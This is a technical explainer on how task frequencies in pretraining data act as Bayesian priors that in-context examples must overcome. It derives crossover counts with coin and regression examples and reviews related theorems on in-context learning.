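# How task frequencies in pretraining data set the priors that in-context examples must overcome

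## The language model as a predictor over a mixture of tasks

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the *log loss* at each position, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 nats for a token given probability 0.9 and 1.39 nats for one given 0.25, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that can use every earlier token in the input to predict the next one.

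Once pretraining ends the parameters can stay fixed, and the predictions still change with the examples in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this *in-context learning*. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, their model GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from such examples or recognised tasks it had already met in training. A very small prompt shows why the second possibility matters:

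```
hotel → hotel
animal → animal
bread →
```

Suppose a prompt gives two examples whose words are spelled the same in English and Spanish, then asks for the output for *bread*. The examples fit both copying, which gives *bread*, and translation into Spanish, which gives *pan*. The model can choose between the tasks by how often each appeared in pretraining. If pretraining contained fifty Spanish word lists for every list of copied words, the odds favor *pan* by fifty to one, a ratio called the *imbalance ratio*. One more example, *milk → leche*, would rule out copying. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) gives a similar example with numbers, in which a certain fourth-degree polynomial continues the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 29, though hardly anyone would give that answer.

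### Pretraining data as a mixture

The usual simplification is that pretraining data is generated one sequence at a time, by picking a task at random with probability equal to its weight and then drawing the whole sequence from that task. A *task*, or component, is any one source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias or one rule for labelling sentences. Tasks of the same form, such as all linear regressions, make up a *task family*.

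*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) defines pretraining data as a mixture of tasks. The model sees only the tokens of each sequence, with no label for the task it came from, so it cannot skip sequences from irrelevant tasks.

This description is literally true of experiments with artificial data, where the experimenters draw the tasks at random, though nobody thinks web text was produced that way. For example, in *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) train transformers on flips of a coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, drawn afresh for every sequence. Training can therefore teach the model which biases occur and how often, but not which one the next sequence will have.

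### Why frequencies become prior weights

Write $w_k$ for the weight of task $k$, and $p_k(x)$ for the probability with which task $k$ generates the sequence $x$. A sequence picked at random from the training data then has probability

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x).$$

Let $q$ be any predictor at all. Its expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_p[-\log p(x)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

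The first part is the randomness of the data, which no choice of $q$ affects. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from $p$ to $q$, written $D(p\|q)$, which is the average extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the data follow $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution. So the predictor with the lowest expected loss, the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, is the mixture $p$. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives this argument. Ortega and colleagues reach the same result for practical training, which replaces the expectation with an average over sampled sequences.

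The mixture looks like a fixed average, and it is easy to miss that it adapts. To get a prediction for the next token, divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_k w_k(n)\; p_k(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}), \qquad w_k(n) = \frac{w_k\, p_k(x_{1:n})}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x_{1:n})}.$$

The predictor averages the predictions of all the tasks. The *prior weight* $w_k$ is the probability of task $k$ before any examples. The *likelihood* $p_k(x_{1:n})$ is the probability of the tokens so far under task $k$. The *posterior weight* $w_k(n)$ is the product of the two, rescaled so that the posterior weights of all tasks sum to one.

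The weights $w_k$ in the second formula are the sampling frequencies from the first, not separately specified beliefs. A predictor that started from other weights would represent a different mixture, and its training loss would be higher by the divergence between the two mixtures, provided the sequences are long enough to tell them apart. If every sequence were a single coin flip, for example, a mixture of two coins would be indistinguishable from one coin with a bias in between. The interpretation of in-context learning in language models as this kind of inference goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021).

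### One flip, by hand

In a lopsided version of Feder and Urbanke's two-coin mixture, coin A lands heads with probability 0.2 and supplies 99% of the sequences, while coin B lands heads with probability 0.8 and supplies 1%. If the first flip of a new sequence is a head, the probability that the coin is B rises from 1% to about 4%.

Out of a million training sequences, 990,000 come from A and 10,000 come from B. The first flip is a head in 198,000 of A's sequences and 8,000 of B's, so B's posterior weight after one head is 8,000 out of 206,000, or 3.9%. The second flip is also a head in 39,600 of these A sequences and 6,400 of these B sequences, which together make up 22.3% of the 206,000. A predictor that minimises log loss must therefore give a second head a probability of 22.3%, which already reflects B's 1% share of the training data.

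| | Before any flip | After one head | After one tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of coin B | 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Log odds of B against A | −4.60 | −3.21 | −5.98 |
| Probability that the next flip is heads | 20.6% | 22.3% | 20.2% |

The *log odds* in the middle row are the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's. Before any flips, they equal ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, the *prior log odds*. Log odds are convenient because the evidence from each flip can be added to them. A head is four times as likely under B as under A, so every head adds ln 4 = 1.39 to B's log odds, and every tail subtracts 1.39.

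When the coin is B, 80% of flips are heads, and the average change per flip is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats. This is the *evidence per example*, and it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from B's distribution to A's. The divergence is the same in both directions for these two coins, but in general it differs, and the relevant direction for a rarer task is from that task to the more common one. The *crossover count*, the number of examples at which B's posterior weight overtakes A's, depends on the size of the 4.60-nat deficit relative to the average gain of 0.83 nats per flip.

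A task's rarity can also increase the loss, but only by a limited amount. Genewein and colleagues show that the mixture's total loss on a sequence exceeds that of the best single task by at most the logarithm of one over that task's prior weight. For coin B, this limit is ln 100, or 4.6 nats in total, regardless of the sequence's length.

### What to count

"One per cent of the data" could mean one per cent of the sequences or one per cent of the tokens. In the derivation it means sequences, because a task is drawn once per sequence. The formal treatments can ignore the difference. Ortega and colleagues, for example, give all their training sequences the same length, so a task's share of the sequences is also its share of the tokens. Real documents vary in length, so the two shares can differ.

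Suppose one task supplies 900 documents of 100 tokens each, and a second supplies 100 documents of 900 tokens each. The second task makes up half of the tokens but only 10% of the documents, and its prior weight is 10%. This is because the loss is lowest when the prediction after a prefix matches how often each continuation follows that prefix in training. At the start of a document, there are 1,000 such occurrences, and 100 of them come from the second task.

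That holds if the model reads whole documents from their beginnings. If the training procedure splits the text into 100-token windows and presents each one without the preceding text, the second task supplies 900 of the 1,800 windows, and its prior weight at the start of a window is 50%. The imbalance ratio falls from 9:1 to 1:1 even though the text is the same. The way the loss is calculated can also change the weights. If the procedure divided each document's loss by the document's length, each token in a short document would count nine times as much as each token in a long one, and the second task's prior weight at the start of a document would fall to about 1.2%.

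Estimating the prior over tasks therefore requires counting how often, during training, the model met the kind of starting point that the prompt presents, with each occurrence weighted as it is in the loss. If the developers train on a source three times, its occurrences count three times, regardless of its size on disk. This count is hard to make for language models, partly because a prompt rarely starts from nothing. A heading, an instruction or just the arrow between two words is already evidence about the task, and it shifts the weights on the possible tasks before the first example is complete.

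When the task counts in the pretraining data are unknown, researchers can infer a prior weight from how a model's predictions change as it sees more in-context examples. This *fitted prior* describes the model's behaviour and need not equal any count in the corpus.

### Two assumptions

All of this concerns an ideal predictor. Carrying it over to an actual network takes two assumptions, which can fail separately.

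The first is that a trained transformer comes close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. According to Genewein and colleagues, some setting of the network's parameters must reproduce that predictor, and training must find that setting. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) also requires negligible generalization error, meaning the network does about as well on new sequences as on its training sequences.

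The first condition looks easier to meet. A predictor needs the earlier tokens to update its weights on the tasks, and a transformer has the whole prompt available. For coins, it needs only the numbers of heads and tails. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer for a closely related computation. The transformer keeps the log-weights of several competing forecasters in a single vector and adds a fixed amount to the log-weight of each forecaster that was right. Because the construction relies on idealised attention and a special token that carries this vector from round to round, it shows what a transformer can represent but not what ordinary pretraining produces.

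Training may not find the right weights. If a predictor models both coins perfectly and differs from the ideal one only in its starting weights, its average total extra loss on a sequence cannot exceed the divergence between the two sets of weights. This limit is 0.64 nats per sequence if the predictor starts coin B at 50% instead of the correct 1%, but only 0.003 nats if it starts B at 2%. Neither limit grows with sequence length. A wrong prior for a rare task does raise the training loss, but an error by a factor of two raises it so little that a network could plausibly keep the error.

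The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports another doubt, from Gabriel Poesia. A Bayesian predictor makes the fewest wrong guesses, but another model can make equally few without behaving like one. He is right, since two predictors that give coin B prior probabilities of 1% and 10% both guess tails on the first two flips, whatever the first one shows, and so make the same number of errors there. Log loss separates them because it scores the probabilities themselves and has a unique minimum. But that minimum determines the predictions only after prefixes that occur in training, and a prompt of stacked examples may resemble no training document. Feder and Urbanke expect the match between model and ideal predictor to fail when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable set of sources, since there is then no single ideal predictor to approximate. They also caution that a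 network can match the ideal loss without computing posterior weights internally.

The second assumption is that the network has learned every task in the mixture equally well. The formula for the posterior uses each task's true probabilities $p_k$, whatever the task's weight, but a network has to learn them from data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that rare task families need enough weight in the mixture for a model to learn them at all. The coin example shows how weak the training pressure to learn a rare task can be. Suppose a network has the right prior for coin B but has learned its bias as 0.6 instead of 0.8. Once the flips have identified the coin, this error adds 0.09 nats per flip to the loss on B's sequences, but B's sequences are only 1% of the data, so the average training loss rises by only 0.0009. The same error also slows the update in the prompt.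 A head now multiplies B's odds by three instead of four, and the average gain per flip on a true B sequence falls from 0.83 to 0.74 nats.

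## How many examples a rarer task needs

Coin B starts 4.60 nats behind coin A and gains 0.83 nats per flip on average, so the two become equally probable after about 5.5 flips. Dividing the starting gap by the average gain per example works for any two tasks, if the examples are independent draws from one task and the model behaves like the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### The crossover formula

Call the commoner task A and the rarer one B, and write $R$ for the imbalance ratio $w_A/w_B$. The posterior weights of the two tasks share a denominator, which cancels in their ratio:

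$$\frac{w_B(n)}{w_A(n)} = \frac{w_B}{w_A}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_B(x_i)}{p_A(x_i)}.$$

Each example multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that example under B divided by its probability under A. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{w_B(n)}{w_A(n)} = -\ln R + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_B(x_i)}{p_A(x_i)}.$$

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper kept secret for decades, called this multiplication the "factor principle" and added logarithms for the same reason. In one of his examples, three intercepted messages all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guessed that the chance of a cipher having a rule that puts those letters there was about 1 in 5,000,000. Random letters in those places would be VG once in 676 times, so each message multiplies the odds on the rule by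 676. The odds are still about 11 to 1 against the rule after two messages, but about 60 to 1 in favor after three.

If the examples come from B, the average value of each term in the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p_B\|p_A)$, the evidence per example. After $n$ examples the log odds average $-\ln R + n\,D(p_B\|p_A)$, which reaches zero at

$$n^* \approx \frac{\ln R}{D(p_B\|p_A)}.$$

This is the crossover count, which for Turing's cipher is ln(5,000,000)/ln 676, or about 2.4 messages. Two messages were therefore too few, and three were more than enough.

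The formula is exact, apart from rounding up to a whole example, when every example carries the same evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) make that simplification in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In their law, each task's contribution is its prior weight multiplied, once per example, by the probability the task gives to an example. Setting two tasks' contributions equal and solving for the number of examples gives the formula above, with the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities in the denominator.

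A task that can change partway through the prompt needs a different calculation. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) derives the same sum for two hidden states and shows that possible switches between them damp or shift the earlier odds before each new observation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) add an exponent to the crossover formula so that evidence can grow more slowly than the number of examples.

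### Imbalance costs little and similarity costs a lot

The table gives the crossover count for two pairs of coins. In the first pair, coins B and A have biases of 0.8 and 0.2, and each flip is worth 0.832 nats. In the second pair, the rare coin has a bias of 0.6 and the common one 0.5, and each flip is worth only 0.0201 nats. The 95% columns give the number of flips at which the rare coin's average log odds correspond to a posterior weight of 95%.

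| Imbalance ratio | Deficit in nats | 0.8 against 0.2: crossover | 0.8 against 0.2: 95% | 0.6 against 0.5: crossover | 0.6 against 0.5: 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.20 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 109 | 255 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 228 | 374 |
| 999 | 6.91 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 343 | 489 |
| 999,999 | 13.82 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 686 | 832 |

Each tenfold rise in imbalance adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats to the deficit. Overcoming that takes about 2.8 more flips for the 0.8 and 0.2 coins and 114 more for the 0.6 and 0.5 coins, whether the ratio goes from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to a million. Each flip multiplies the odds; a flip of the 0.8 coin raises its odds against the 0.2 coin by a factor of 2.3 on (geometric) average. The number of flips needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the ratio, and squaring the ratio only doubles it.

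Because the crossover count grows with the logarithm of the imbalance, a developer who wants to halve the count by changing the training data would have to reduce the imbalance to its square root. For a ratio of 99, that means reducing it to about 10, which raises the rare task's share from 1% to 9%. The logarithm also lets a researcher predict the crossover count fairly well from a rough estimate of the imbalance. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the prediction by 0.8 flips for the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, although the shift is 34 flips for the 0.6 and 0.5 coins.

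Raising the rarer task's posterior weight from 50% to 95% takes another ln 19 = 2.94 nats, since 95% means odds of 19 to 1. This increment is the same in every row of the table and amounts to 3.5 more flips for the 0.8 and 0.2 coins and 146 more for the 0.6 and 0.5 coins. When the tasks are very similar and the imbalance is low, most of the examples are needed to get from 50% to 95%.

The crossover count is the logarithm of the frequency ratio divided by the evidence per example, so halving the evidence doubles the count. For coins that differ only slightly, the evidence per flip is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between their biases. Replacing the 0.6 coin with a 0.55 coin halves its distance from 0.5, which cuts the evidence to 0.0050 nats per flip and raises the crossover count at a ratio of 99 from 228 to about 917. With the 0.6 coin, the ratio would have to rise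 from 99 to about 100 million to produce the same increase.

Language tasks differ less uniformly than coins do, because two rules for labelling sentences can agree on most of them. Suppose 5% of the labels in the training data are wrong whichever rule is in use. Only sentences on which the rules disagree help identify the rule, and each provides 2.65 nats of evidence on average. If the rules disagree on half of all sentences, the average evidence per example is 1.33 nats, and a rule with an imbalance ratio of 99 against it needs about 3.5 examples. If they disagree on one sentence in twenty, that rule needs about 35.

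People often choose the examples in a real prompt, and which examples they choose can matter more than how many, as with *milk → leche* in the choice between copying and translating. The formula uses an average over examples that the task generates, so a person who picks only informative ones can do much better than the average.

### How much the count varies

For the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, each flip moves the log odds up or down by ln 4, so the log odds follow a *random walk*, a path of random steps. The posterior depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up. A lead of three heads multiplies the rare coin's odds by 64, which isn't enough to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against it. A lead of four multiplies them by 256, so the rare coin first becomes more likely than the common one at that point.

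Each flip of the 0.8 coin adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the lead on average, so reaching a lead of four takes an average of 4/0.6 = 6.7 flips. The formula gives 5.5 because it counts flips only until the odds are exactly even, a point the lead skips because it changes in whole steps. At a lead of four, the odds already favor the rare coin 256 to 99, a probability of 72%. The gap between the formula and the actual average depends on where the ratio falls between powers of four. At a ratio of 999, the required lead is five, since 4⁵ is 1,024, and the average of 8.3 flips matches the formula almost exactly.

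Individual sequences vary widely around these averages. The first four flips of the 0.8 coin are all heads 41% of the time, which puts the crossover at the fourth flip. The crossover happens by the sixth flip in 67% of sequences and by the tenth in 90%, but takes more than twelve flips in about 6%. It can also reverse. In a quarter of sequences, later tails reduce the lead of heads over tails to three, which makes the common coin more probable again.

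The crossing time varies more, relative to its average, for the 0.6 and 0.5 coins. Their crossover count at a ratio of 99 is 228, but after 228 flips the log odds have a standard deviation of 3.0 nats around zero, so odds of 20 to 1 either way would be unremarkable. The first crossing comes after about 230 flips on average, with a standard deviation of about 150. Experimenters therefore have to average over many prompts to measure a crossover count, especially when the tasks are similar. The relative spread shrinks as the imbalance grows. For the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, the standard deviation of the crossing time falls from 52% of its average at a ratio of 99 to 33% at 999,999.

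Chance can also mislead the predictor in the other direction, when flips of the common coin happen to look like flips of the rare one. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) uses Ville's 1939 inequality, which implies that in a sequence from the common task, the probability that the rare task ever overtakes the common one is at most $1/R$. For the coins, the exact probability is 1/256, well below the bound of 1/99.

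In a million training sequences, the rare coin therefore overtakes the common one in about 3,870 of the 990,000 sequences from the common coin, and eventually in all 10,000 of its own. So 72% of the sequences that reach a lead of four come from the rare coin, which is the posterior weight the predictor gives it there. A predictor that switched sooner would be overconfident, because too many of its switches would happen on sequences from the common coin. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that any rule with an error rate of at most $1/R$ on the common task needs at least $\ln R / D(p_B\|p_A)$ examples on average to recognise the rare one.

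### Many tasks at once

Turing called his own calculation "to some extent fallacious" because it considered only two possibilities, a permanent rule and random letters. It left out, for example, the possibility that the rule held for only one day. Pretraining data contain many tasks, so a task that becomes more probable than the most common one may still not determine the prediction.

Suppose ninety-nine coins, all with biases very close to 0.2, each supply 1% of the sequences, and a coin with bias 0.8 supplies the last 1%. After a single head, the 0.8 coin is four times as probable as each of the others. Its posterior probability is still only 3.9%, the same as when one 0.2 coin supplied the whole 99%, because the probabilities of the similar coins add up. It still takes about 5.5 flips for the 0.8 coin to outweigh them together. Dividing the common data more finely into tasks greatly changes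 the imbalance ratio between single tasks without changing the prediction, so that ratio is a poor guide when many common tasks resemble one another.

Pooling also matters when task frequencies have a long tail. In a *Zipf distribution*, frequency falls as a power of rank. With an exponent of one, the task at rank 10 is a tenth as common as the top task, and the task at rank 1,000 is a thousandth as common. The next table is for a million such tasks, assuming each example of the task in question provides 0.832 nats of evidence for that task. The third column compares it with the top task alone, and the fourth with all the other tasks together, assuming they all give its examples the same probability.

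| Rank | Share of the sequences | Examples to overtake the top task | Examples to outweigh all other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 144 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,439 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 14,393 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 14.4 million | 16.6 | 19.8 |

The top task supplies about 7% of the sequences, so counting all the competing tasks instead of only the top one makes the opposing weight up to 14.4 times as large. This adds at most 2.67 nats, or 3.2 examples. A predictor that had learned all million tasks perfectly could still identify the rarest one from about twenty examples. With a general exponent $s$, the task at rank $r$ starts $s\ln r$ nats behind the top task, so doubling the exponent doubles the third column.

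A very rare task needs far fewer examples if task frequencies follow a power law than if they fall exponentially, because a power law declines more slowly. If each task were half as common as the one before it, the task at rank 1,000 would start 692 nats behind the top task and need more than 800 examples. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* reports the same contrast for continuous families of tasks. For tasks far from the center of the training distribution, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the distance if frequencies follow a power law, and with a power of the distance if they fall exponentially.

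The number of examples needed also depends on how closely the other tasks resemble the one in the prompt. Suppose the training data contain the 0.2 coin with a weight of 98%, and two coins with biases 0.7 and 0.8 at 1% each. If the prompt shows flips of the 0.8 coin, the 0.2 coin becomes improbable within about ten flips. Reaching odds of 19 to 1 for the 0.8 coin over the 0.7 coin takes about 114 flips, even though the two start with equal weight, because each flip provides only 0.026 nats of evidence on average. Meanwhile, the predicted probability of heads lies between 0.7 and 0.8, so the remaining uncertainty has little effect on the prediction. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) states that, in general, with many examples, the least distinguishable alternative controls how fast the remaining error shrinks, and the prior affects only a constant factor.

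### Divergence has a direction

For most pairs of tasks, the crossover count depends on which task is rarer, though it doesn't for the 0.8 and 0.2 coins. For example, a fair coin and a two-headed coin might appear at a ratio of 99 to 1. If the two-headed coin is rarer, each head doubles its odds, and it takes seven heads in a row to overtake the fair coin. If the fair coin is rarer, the first tail proves that the coin is fair, which takes two flips on average.

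The formula works well in the first case, giving 6.6 flips. In the second case, the divergence is infinite because the fair coin can land tails and the two-headed coin can't. The formula then gives zero flips, because it uses an average that leaves out the wait for the first tail. For coins with biases of 0.1 and 0.5, the divergence is finite in both directions. At a ratio of 99, the 0.1 coin needs 12.5 flips when it is the rare one, and the 0.5 coin needs 9.0 when it is.

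A rare task takes few examples to identify if it often produces examples that the common task almost never produces, but it takes more if all of its examples are also fairly ordinary under the common task. To estimate a crossover count, a researcher therefore has to average the log likelihood ratio over examples of the rare task.

### A weight of zero

A rarer task needs more examples, but enough examples can overcome any prior above zero. A task with prior odds of a billion to one against it starts 20.7 nats behind, which takes about 25 flips to make up if the tasks are coins with heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the prior is exactly zero, no number of examples is enough, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

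The predictor then converges on whichever task in the mixture fits best. If the training data contain only the 0.8 and 0.2 coins and the sequence comes from a coin with bias 0.6, the predicted probability of heads approaches 0.8 and stays there, however long the sequence. Tong and colleagues make the same point about a complete task that was absent from pretraining, but add that a model may still be able to carry it out as a series of steps that each appeared in pretraining.

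### Gradual predictions and sudden switches

As examples are added, the posterior weights shift gradually, but the most probable task changes at a single point. Whether the model's predictions change gradually or abruptly depends on what it has to produce. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* defines the ideal prediction as the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior weights. With squared error, that is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior. With a loss that counts wrong answers, it is the most probable answer.

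For example, suppose the common regression function predicts 0 for some input and the rare one predicts 10. If the common function is 99 times as probable before any examples, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.1. This prediction rises to 5 when the two functions are equally probable and to 9.5 when the rare one has a probability of 95%. A system that used only the most probable function would predict 0 until the rare function became more probable, and 10 after that.

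For the prediction to go from 1 to 9, the log odds must rise by 2 ln 9 = 4.39 nats, which takes 5.3 examples at 0.832 nats each or 218 at 0.0201. A higher imbalance ratio makes the prediction start rising later in the prompt but doesn't change how many examples the rise takes.

Even an output that switches suddenly may switch before or after the crossover, the point where the rare task becomes more probable than the common one. Suppose a rare coin lands heads 80% of the time and a common coin 40%. Heads becomes the more probable next flip once the rare coin's posterior weight passes 25%. If the common coin starts out 99 times as probable, that takes about 10.4 flips of the rare coin, while the crossover takes about 13.7. An experimenter who recorded only the model's best guesses would place the crossover about three flips too early.

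## Theorems for many tasks, continuous tasks and mismatched prompts

The crossover formula assumes that every example is an independent draw from one of a few tasks and looks as it did in pretraining. Few prompts meet those conditions. Web pages seldom consist of short question-and-answer pairs separated by line breaks, and a regression function can have any of infinitely many slopes, so no single slope has a positive prior weight. Several theorems relax these conditions, but most are less precise about how many examples a rare task needs.

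### Prompts that look unlike pretraining text

Xie and colleagues treat each task as a *hidden Markov model*, which generates text by moving at random between unobserved states and emitting a token from each. A pretraining document is one unbroken run of a single model, while a prompt with several examples is a series of short runs joined by a separator. Each join forces a jump between states that may be very unlikely in continuous text. These jumps are improbable under every task, but more so under some than others, so the joins can act as evidence for the wrong task.

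The examples still identify the right task if, for every competing task, the tokens inside an example provide more evidence on average than the separator and the restart can remove. Suppose the tokens provide 3 nats per example against some competitor. If the separator and the restart can remove at most 2 nats, at least 1 nat per example remains, and enough examples will favor the right task over that competitor. If they can remove 4, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the prompt may still work.

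This condition doesn't include the prior, because any positive prior weight is enough with infinitely many examples. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* points out that Xie and colleagues prove their result only in that infinite limit, and only for a model that has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't give the number of examples a rare task needs.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small synthetic dataset whose documents come from five hidden Markov models. Transformers trained on it became more accurate as the prompt gained examples and as each example grew longer. Examples didn't help when all the training documents came from a single hidden Markov model, or when the prompt came from one outside the five. The five models contributed equally to the training data, so the experiments don't show how imbalance delays the improvement.

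### A finite number of examples

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* replaces the infinite limit with a definite number. Its theorem asks for enough examples to meet two requirements. One guards against an unlucky run of examples and doesn't involve the prior. The other does, and the prior's contribution to it is

$$\frac{2\ln(1/c_3)}{\Delta-8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}}.$$

Here $c_3$ is the smallest prior weight of any task, and $\Delta$ is the evidence per example against the most similar competing task. The constant $c_2$ is a lower bound on the probability of any token after any text, and $c_1$ measures how close two passages separated by a line break are to being independent, with 1 meaning exactly independent.

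The expression has the same form as the crossover count, a logarithm of rarity divided by evidence per example, so the logarithmic cost of rarity survives in a much more general setting. The denominator is far more pessimistic, however. It subtracts a penalty from the evidence to cover the worst damage that separators, and even wrong labels, could do. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, $c_2$ cannot exceed 1/50, so each example must carry more than 31 nats before the theorem applies at all. With 50,000 tokens, the minimum is 87 nats. (The paper's final theorem states the condition without the factor of eight, but its proof relies on a lemma that needs it.)

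The coin example shows how loose the theorem's bound is. Suppose each example is a string of twenty flips of the 0.8 coin, the only alternative is the 0.2 coin, and the separator is ignored. Each example then carries 16.6 nats, from which the theorem subtracts 12.9. For 95% confidence, the requirement that guards against bad luck takes about 180 examples, while the one that contains the prior takes only about 21 if the 0.8 coin has a prior weight of 1%. Both requirements must hold, so the theorem asks for about 180 examples, and this number would not change until the prior weight fell to around $10^{-130}$. An ideal predictor needs about 5.5 flips, which is less than one such example. The theorem is good evidence that the number of extra examples a task needs grows at most logarithmically with its rarity, but the bound is too loose for choosing the length of a prompt.

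It assumes that the trained model's probabilities are close to the true ones after every possible prefix, including prompts that never occur in pretraining. It also assumes that every task has a prior weight of at least $c_3$, so there can be at most $1/c_3$ tasks. This excludes continuous families such as all linear regressions.

### Clusters of tasks

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse a continuous family of tasks that form clusters. Each task is a noisy linear regression with its own slope and typical inputs. The prior over tasks is a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, one for each cluster. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error uses the posterior average of the slopes.

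Examples change this average in two ways. They *reweight* the clusters, just as they reweight single tasks in the two-task calculation. They also *shift* the center of every cluster toward the function that the examples follow. With one input variable and labels free of noise, the center of cluster $m$ moves from $w_m$ to

$$\tilde w_m=\frac{w_m+k\,\delta\,\overline{x^2}\,w^*}{1+k\,\delta\,\overline{x^2}},\qquad \delta=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2},$$

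where $k$ is the number of examples, $w^*$ is the true slope and $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared input. The ratio $\delta$ compares the spread of slopes within a cluster to the label noise that the predictor expects. In a tight cluster $\delta$ is small and the center moves slowly, so the first few examples mostly choose between clusters. Lin and Lee call this *task retrieval*, and they use *task learning* for the later stage in which shifting dominates.

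A cluster's prior weight affects how the clusters are reweighted but not how their centers shift. Imbalance therefore delays the retrieval of a rare cluster without changing how fast the centers move. If a cluster is rare enough, or if the candidates aren't separated by tight clustering, the predictor can learn the function by moving a common cluster's center before it retrieves the rare one.

### Why error can rise first

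On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip on GINC and attributed it to the unfamiliar structure of the prompt. Lin and Lee's alternative explanation is that the first examples lead the model to retrieve the wrong cluster.

Their simplest case has two equally common clusters. One has inputs around +1 and slopes around −1, and the other has inputs around −1 and slopes around +1. The prompt combines inputs around +1 with a slope of +1, so its inputs resemble the first cluster and its labels fit the second. Inputs vary little within a cluster, so with their settings each input adds an average of 2 nats of evidence for the first cluster, which has the wrong slope. The predictor assumes noisy labels, so each label adds only 1 nat for the second. The net evidence for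 the first cluster therefore grows by an average of 1 nat per example.

Suppose the new input is 1, so the correct answer is also 1. With no examples, the input gives the wrong cluster a weight of 88%, and the prediction is −0.76. After four typical examples, the wrong cluster's weight rises above 99%, and the prediction worsens to nearly −1.

Only the shift can correct this, and it is slow here because the clusters are tight. The wrong cluster's center moves from −1 to about −0.92 after 32 examples, to zero after about 800, and to 0.82 after 8,000. Lin and Lee find the same turning point in their computed errors, where retrieval dominates up to about 32 examples. They also prove that error must rise at some point if the clusters are tight enough and predictions based on the most misleading cluster are worse than the model's predictions with no examples.

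All the settings they report use equal weights, but their formula also applies to unequal ones. If the misleading cluster were 99 times rarer than the other, its log weight would start 4.6 nats lower, and it would outweigh the other after about three examples. Making it rarer would delay the rise in error but not prevent it.

A translation prompt they gave to GPT-3.5 looks like a real case of the same failure. The prompt contained an English question about the color of an apple, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the color of a banana. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it. That fits retrieval of the wrong task, but neither this single prompt nor the LAMBADA scores can rule out Xie and colleagues' explanation.

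### Why retrieval helps only up to a point

Retrieving a familiar task can also help when the examples have biased labels. If the prompt still resembles a known task, a few examples make that task more probable, and the predictor answers correctly despite the labels. With more examples, it begins to fit the bias. Lin and Lee's bound on the error has one term that falls exponentially as the right task becomes more probable, and another that at first grows with the square of the number of examples.

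They tested this on GPT-4 with examples of an altered form of addition. The table gives the error rate measured against ordinary addition and against the altered rule.

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error against ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error against altered addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

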